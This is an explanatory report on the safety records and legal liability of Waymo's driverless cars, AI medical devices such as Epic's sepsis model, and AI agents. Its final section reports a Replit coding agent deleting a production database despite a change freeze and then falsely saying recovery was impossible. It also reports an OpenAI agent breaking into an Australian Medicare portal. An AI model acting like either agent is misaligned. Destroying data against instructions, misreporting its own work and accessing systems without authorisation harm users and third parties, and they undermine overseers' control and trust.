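Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Operators of driverless cars must report even minor collisions, while makers of driver-assistance systems must report only more serious crashes in which the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Companies do not have to report mileage under this requirement, so anyone calculating a crash rate also needs the company's own mileage figures.

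Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities, adjusted to reflect the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
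|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own crash rates, to those counts. The intervals don't include any uncertainty in the figures for human drivers, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger, but chance could not plausibly explain reductions this large.

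The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injuries compared with 169 for human drivers. These 88 crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. In many of them, another driver probably hit a Waymo from behind, which Waymo's software can do less to prevent.

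An earlier version of the comparison, by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, passed peer review in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction in intersection crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent nonprofit research group, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Its researchers read 736 reports of autonomous-vehicle crashes filed between July 2021 and December 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. They also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

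The IIHS results varied by city. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable.

Critics have raised several reasonable objections to these comparisons. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from the data and raises the human figure to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. The serious-injury figure has no such correction, but it is based on only three crashes, and Waymo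 leaves a crash out of that category until it has the police report. If three more crashes were found to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

The human figures also exclude freeways, so they are a poor benchmark for Waymo's performance there. Waymo's cars stay on roads the company has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are rare (Quartz, 2026). Results for a single city can also be misleading. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22.

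Another objection is that human drivers set too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. It had 90% fewer than human drivers of the newest cars, a somewhat harder test because those cars have features such as automatic braking. Differences in such equipment therefore explain little of the gap. However, neither comparison isolates sober, attentive drivers.

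### How many miles without a death

Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. The RAND Corporation's 2016 study *Driving to Safety* used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. The rule of three gives the answer:

n = 3 / (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

At the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars were less than four million miles short of this distance of 275 million miles. Waymo has said that its cars drive over four million miles a week, so they must have passed it in early July and had probably driven about 350 million miles by December.

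But the calculation requires a record without deaths. At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and a second vehicle then struck the rider. Neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the national rate also includes deaths that a given driver could not have prevented. Each death raises the distance required:

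| Deaths | Miles needed to show that a fleet is no worse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

If both deaths count, Waymo still has a long way to go. Counting them in full is a little harsh on Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Leaving them out is too generous unless the human rate also excludes crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

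A fleet that meets this test has shown only that it is no worse than human drivers. A fleet that is truly 20% safer would need to drive roughly 11 billion miles to show it, though a much safer fleet could prove its advantage sooner. The calculation also assumes that the product stays the same, but Waymo has replaced its software many times. At four million miles a week, a version used for three months would drive only about 52 million miles. For now the serious-injury figures are better evidence than the death figures, but even they can't rule out a dangerous fault in the latest release.

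### How a software recall works

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA that identifies the vehicles, the defect and the remedy. A car recalled for a faulty axle goes back to a dealer, but the manufacturer usually fixes faulty software by sending an update over a mobile connection. Waymo owns all its driverless cars, so it has no other owners to notify and can finish the repair before it files the report.

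Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because they could hit barriers such as gates and chains. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and identified seven such collisions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo had already found the problem itself and was working on updates. It later told NHTSA about nine more collisions, and none of the 16 injured anyone. Waymo installed the final update on the whole fleet by 26 December 2024 but did not announce the recall until May 2025, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". In the report, Waymo says the new software made such collisions much less likely but does not claim to have eliminated them.

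The school bus fault was a regression. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could then treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on.

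Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed an update that made its cars prioritize staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. In December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

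Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

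The update may still have helped. While the faulty release was in use, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, or some 18 million miles in the nine weeks before the repair was complete. In the first half of 2026 they drove about 100 million. If 60% of the incidents had come in that later period, the rate per mile would still have fallen by about three-quarters. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA still has to establish whether the later incidents had the same cause.

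Waymo has filed four more recalls since then:

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until an update is ready |
| July 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, completed on 29 June |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Still in development |
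| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, completed on 6 November |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall four days later. The restrictions kept the cars away from the conditions that triggered the software fault but did not fix it.

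The freeway repair was less successful. In April six Waymos had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven entered closed lanes near San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. By November California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after more of them entered construction zones. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

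Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed the two November recalls. The recalls cover its entire driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports no collisions from the closed lanes. The hand-signal recall followed one collision, involving a Waymo that had been obeying an officer before the officer was briefly hidden from view.

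### Safer than average but still defective

Waymo's recalls show that a fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still have safety defects. A low crash rate doesn't excuse a specific fault that the maker can correct. Waymo discussed "comparative risk" with NHTSA during the investigation into gates and chains, but still filed a recall. It also filed one over school buses, after its safety board looked at how often people pass them illegally.

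The result in court depends on what the jury compares the car with, and the car will often do well against a human driver. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that its car had braked to under 6 mph before the impact and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But a very careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough. Comparison with a human would not help Waymo in a case about passing a school bus with its lights flashing, because a person who did that would also break the law.

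Comparing the car with the best available system is more demanding. It would encourage makers to keep improving after their cars become safer than human drivers, but it could also make every system except the safest one defective. American law's "reasonable alternative design" need not be the best on the market. A court would also have to compare different companies' records, and few companies publish their mileage and crashes in as much detail as Waymo does.

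It is usually fairest to compare the car with the same car after a feasible fix, because that comparison concerns the fault that injured the claimant. Suppose a $2 million update would have prevented ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, with an average loss of $400,000 each. The update would have prevented $4 million in losses, twice its cost, so under the Hand formula it was careless to leave it out. The 841 injury crashes that Waymo avoided don't change the calculation, because it would have avoided them with the update too. In the school bus case, an injured child's lawyer could also point to the software in use before August 2025, which did not have the fault.

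Average safety still matters when a fix has side effects. Both the school bus fault and the freeway fault arose partly because the software weighted one risk too heavily against another. A car that stops for every puddle might prevent drownings but cause more rear-end crashes. The maker should be able to defend itself by showing that a proposed fix would have injured more people than it saved, which requires evidence about the whole system.

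The strongest case for a broader defence is that liability could delay cars that save lives. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. But ordinary compensation should not hold back a much safer fleet. A fleet with 92% fewer injury claims could pay them all and still spend less than human drivers' insurers do, unless its average claim cost more than 12 times as much. Punitive damages could raise costs that far. A good overall safety record is relevant to those damages because it is evidence that the company did not disregard safety, but it would be a weak defence if the company had known about the particular fault and left it in place.

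## AI medical devices

The maker of an AI medical device usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Waymo needed no such federal approval for its software, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. But the FDA seldom requires proof that a device helps patients, and the type of permission it gives affects whether an injured patient can sue the maker.

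### Three routes to the American market

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed all 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026. Each entry is one authorisation, so a product can appear again when its maker submits a new version. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries. The review times below come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) and cover devices up to 2024.

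| Route | What the maker must show | Entries | Median review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | 1,553 (96.2%) | 134 days |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk is reasonably safe and effective | 40 (2.5%) | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) | 349 days |

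Under the 510(k) route, the maker names an existing device, called the predicate, and shows that the new device has the same purpose and raises no new questions of safety. It can often do this with tests on stored scans or records, without trying the device on new patients. Once cleared, the device can itself serve as a predicate. By Alshahrani's count, 22 of the 40 De Novo grants opened categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) argues that gaps in the evidence pass down these chains, because many predicates never had a rigorous clinical test either. The route makes more sense for software that removes noise from a scan than for software that decides which patients a doctor sees first.

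Federal law excludes certain "clinical decision support" programs from FDA review, broadly those that advise a professional and explain the advice well enough for the professional to check it. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that much of the earlier policy remains. General chatbots also mostly go without review, because their makers do not sell them for diagnosis.

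Many tools that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have operated as decision support, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). Bayesian Health instead sought clearance for its continuous monitoring system. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that the agency received the application on 6 March 2025 and found the device substantially equivalent on 30 April 2026. The review took about three times as long as the median.

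### Updates agreed in advance

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which is impractical for makers that want to retrain their software every few months. A predetermined change control plan avoids repeat applications. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and install them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then release any update that stays within the plan.

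For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of the tumours in a reserved set of scans, with no more than 8% false alarms. Only a version that met both limits could go to hospitals at once. The maker would need to submit a new application to train the program to find a different disease. Providers of hosted chatbots, by contrast, can change their models without showing test results to any regulator.

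The plan's usefulness depends on which tests it includes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers found only between screenings, the share was 44.5%, down from 45.0%. Testing only the first kind would show a clear improvement, even though the new version was no better at finding the cancers that radiologists had missed.

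### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of American hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018, the company released a sepsis model that calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed and validated the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

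Researchers usually judge a sepsis prediction model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but University of Michigan researchers measured only 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays.

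Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Doctors had often acted already, and the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

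Epic's tests had given better results partly because they set the model an easier task. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could learn that patients already on treatment for sepsis were likely to have it. A later study that used only data from before any treatment or medical test found the model no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two Houston emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

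Epic replied to the 2021 study that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it produces fewer false alarms. It does, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. Epic had better support from a study at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the warnings there led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Even a weak model may help if the hospital has someone ready to act on its alerts.

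Epic released a second version in 2022, which it described to Becker's Hospital Review for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version replaced a simple statistical formula with an ensemble of decision trees, let each hospital system retrain the model on its own patients, and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that did not exist when Epic developed the first model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area.

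| Test | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2021 study | 0.63 | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Version 2, four health systems, retrained locally | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Boston area, one result per stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Version 2, Boston area, each prediction counted | 0.62 | 4% |

The second version of the sepsis model is clearly better. But the four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 out of 100 to catch 60% of cases, so a threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and including them lowers the share caught there to about 42%.

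The last two rows describe the same model and the same patients. The usual method counts each stay once, using the patient's highest score, and for patients with sepsis it includes only the hours just before onset, which nurses can't identify in advance. Tuttle and colleagues found 24 false alerts for every true one when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each alarm, a common way to reduce interruptions for staff, cut the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, useful ones.

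A sepsis model's score also depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a locally trained second version of the model on 198,494 visits. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions was used. A hospital comparing vendors' scores therefore needs to know the definition and the unit of counting behind each one.

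### What the Swedish mammography trial adds

All these sepsis studies measured how well the model predicted sepsis, but most did not measure whether using it improved patients' outcomes. A randomised trial can test this, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports one on 105,934 Swedish women. For half of them, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. For the other half, an AI program scored each mammogram, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

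| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those found between screenings, either because screening missed them or because they grew quickly afterwards. According to the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, they were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it met that standard while reducing the radiologists' workload.

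Because women were randomly assigned to get the AI reading or not, the two groups should have been alike in age, health and everything else. Any difference in results too large to be chance must then come from the AI and how radiologists used it. A test on stored mammograms can't show how radiologists respond to the AI, such as whether they ignore good advice or trust bad advice. It also can't show what follow-up would have found when the AI marked a spot that the original radiologist ignored. If no cancer appeared later, the test counts the mark as a false alarm, even though a biopsy might have found cancer.

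Stored data can also differ from a hospital's current data. Google's mammography AI detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, when tested on 115,973 stored mammograms from British screening services. When it ran live at 12 sites, without influencing care, the incoming data had shifted enough that the AI needed a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026).

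The Swedish result also has limits. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have become apparent within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial has not yet shown how many. The trial also tested version 1.7 of its program, the older of the two versions compared above. American clinics would be replacing a different standard, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there.

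### What recalls reveal

Few devices have a trial like this, so researchers have looked for problems in recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general.

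Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link among 903 devices. Of these, 43 had been recalled, after a median of 15 months. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, a typical device's estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but both estimates were very uncertain. Missing validation is a reasonable warning sign, but these studies don't show that it causes recalls.

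The type of device was a better predictor of recalls. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only products. A recall of an AI device may have nothing to do with the AI, since a scanner with an AI feature can be recalled because it overheats. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors push such companies to launch early. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units, which gives customers more chances to find a fault.

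Recalls and adverse-event reports, in which makers, hospitals and doctors describe suspected harm, can't be used to calculate an error rate because the databases don't record how often people used a device. Each recall is a single decision by a maker, whether the fault affected ten scans or a million, and a maker that monitors its product closely may recall it more often than a careless one. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that were not labelled as recalls.

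Most wrong outputs also leave no trace. Someone notices when a device crashes, but a doctor may never learn that it overlooked a visible tumour. Ren and colleagues searched safety notices from 18 European countries and an American database of incident reports, and found nothing about 826 of the 903 devices. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no earlier report in either source. Epic's first model missed 1,709 cases at one health system in under a year, and counting them required researchers with access to the patients' records.

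### Who can be sued

A patient harmed after an AI error may sue the maker or the hospital, or sue the doctor for malpractice (professional negligence). A claim against the maker depends heavily on how the device reached the market. A 1976 federal law stops states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to federal ones. The Supreme Court has interpreted this law in two cases involving the manufacturer Medtronic.

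In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a failed pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route. The court let her claims proceed because that review is "focused on equivalence, not safety", so the FDA had never required the pacemaker to have any particular design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter with premarket approval had burst during a heart procedure. The court barred the main claims by eight votes to one. The FDA had examined the catheter's design for safety and allowed almost no departure from it, so a jury that found the design defective would in effect impose a different requirement.

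The best argument for *Riegel* is that the FDA considers everyone a device might help or harm, while a jury sees only the person the device injured. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, did not believe Congress had meant to take away injured patients' remedy when it passed a law to protect them. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements. If an approved device has a change control plan, releasing an update that failed the plan's tests should count as breaking those requirements.

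Few makers of AI devices can rely on *Riegel*, because only 21 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list went through premarket approval. Makers of 510(k) devices can tell a jury about their clearance, but clearance does not bar the claim. The Supreme Court has not decided how *Riegel* applies to De Novo devices. Makers of decision-support software that the FDA never reviewed have no approval to invoke, but they may argue that the software isn't a product or that the doctor made the decision. Makers of medical products can also usually meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient.

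A hospital that deploys a tool like Epic's makes decisions that the maker can't make alone, such as where to set the alert threshold and who receives the alerts. It also has the records needed to check the results. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital system test the model on its own patients. A hospital that never did so would find it hard to show reasonable care. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, years after the evidence against it appeared.

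A patient suing one of those hospitals would still have to prove causation. Doctors often recognise sepsis without the software, and if they treated the patient promptly, a missed alert made no difference. If they treated the patient late, the patient would have to show that the second version would have raised an alert in time and that somebody would have acted on it. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the second version saves lives.

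### Following or overriding the AI

A doctor must give the care that a reasonably careful doctor would give in the same circumstances. Following a program's advice is no defence if such a doctor would have seen that the advice was wrong, and a doctor who rejects advice that proves right is not careless for that reason alone. However, jurors learn about the advice when they already know that the patient was harmed.

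Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how people judge a doctor's choice to accept or reject AI advice in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* About 2,000 American adults each read one version of a story in which an AI recommended a drug dose and the patient was later harmed. The advice was either standard or unusual, and the doctor either accepted or rejected it. Participants judged doctors more favourably if they had accepted standard advice than if they had rejected it. Rejecting unusual advice gave no comparable protection. The results suggest that jurors value both ordinary practice and agreement with the AI.

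In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version, but 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the brain bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%.

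Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced support for the patient in the brain-bleed case from 73% to 49%, but made much less difference in the cancer case. The false-alarm rate could matter a great deal in a lawsuit involving a tool like Epic's first model. A doctor who dismissed all its alerts at Michigan would have been right about 88% of them, but a lawsuit would concern one of the other 12%. In both experiments, people answered alone after reading a short summary, whereas jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the size of these effects in court is uncertain.

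If doctors expect to be blamed for overriding an AI, they have a reason to follow up everything it flags, including findings they consider harmless. That would mean more needless biopsies and could use up the time the software was meant to save. The Swedish trial found no rise in false alarms, but Sweden compensates many injured patients through an insurance scheme that does not require proof of negligence. American radiologists, who face malpractice suits, might respond to the same software more defensively.

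## AI agents and coding tools: errors, contracts and insurance

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a database. It may act before anyone has seen its decision, whereas a doctor can reject an AI program's advice before it affects a patient. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. When an error causes a loss of money, data or time but no injury, contracts and insurance usually matter more than product liability law.

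### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app with it for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live production database. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters.

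Several ordinary safeguards were missing. Engineers normally experiment on a separate development database so that mistakes can't reach live data, but Replit used one database for both development and live data. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and no technical lock enforced it. The agent could also run a destructive command without a person's approval.

The agent then wrote to Lemkin that he could not reverse the deletion, but he tried the rollback function anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr attributes the false answer to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also generated an apology stating that it had panicked, but a model's account of its own error is poor evidence of what went wrong.

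Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit says the agent can now read production data but not change it. Publishing an app still applies changes in the development database's structure to the production database, but Replit flags those that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. A user who approves a bad change can restore an earlier state of the production database. Replit's *Data recovery* gives customers on its Core plan seven days of history.

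The speed of these changes suggests that a safer design was already available. American federal courts don't let a jury treat a later fix as proof of a defect, but they may admit it to show that the fix was feasible if the company denies that. A claimant could also point out that separating the databases was standard practice. The larger obstacle would be that Lemkin got the data back, and the days he lost are a financial loss, which product liability law rarely covers.

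### The Australian Medicare portal

An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the same about personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

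Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the slow disclosure of the breach from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, which had gone to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

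Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure. The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation in 2027. Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer in this matter, so no terms of service limited what it could claim. Its known losses seem to be mainly the cost of investigating and repairing the portal.

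### How often agents and AI-written code fail

Neither incident shows how often these agents fail, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tasks their agents completed safely. Controlled tests produce failure rates, but their definitions of failure differ widely.

In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks. The models produced code with a known type of security flaw 45% of the time. Veracode chose tasks that could be solved either securely or insecurely, so the rate in everyday programming should be lower. Veracode didn't give human programmers the same tasks, so the test can't show whether people would have done better.

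*Echoes of AI* (2025), by Markus Borg and colleagues, compared how easily people could extend code written with and without an AI assistant. The experiment had 151 participants, mostly professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with an assistant and others without one, and a second group then extended the code without AI. There was no significant difference in how long this took or in the quality of the result. Because the programmers who used an assistant remained in charge of the code, the experiment is not evidence about agents working alone.

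In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the projects' automated tests, even after METR adjusted for their rejection of some human-written changes. Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or did not do its job. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

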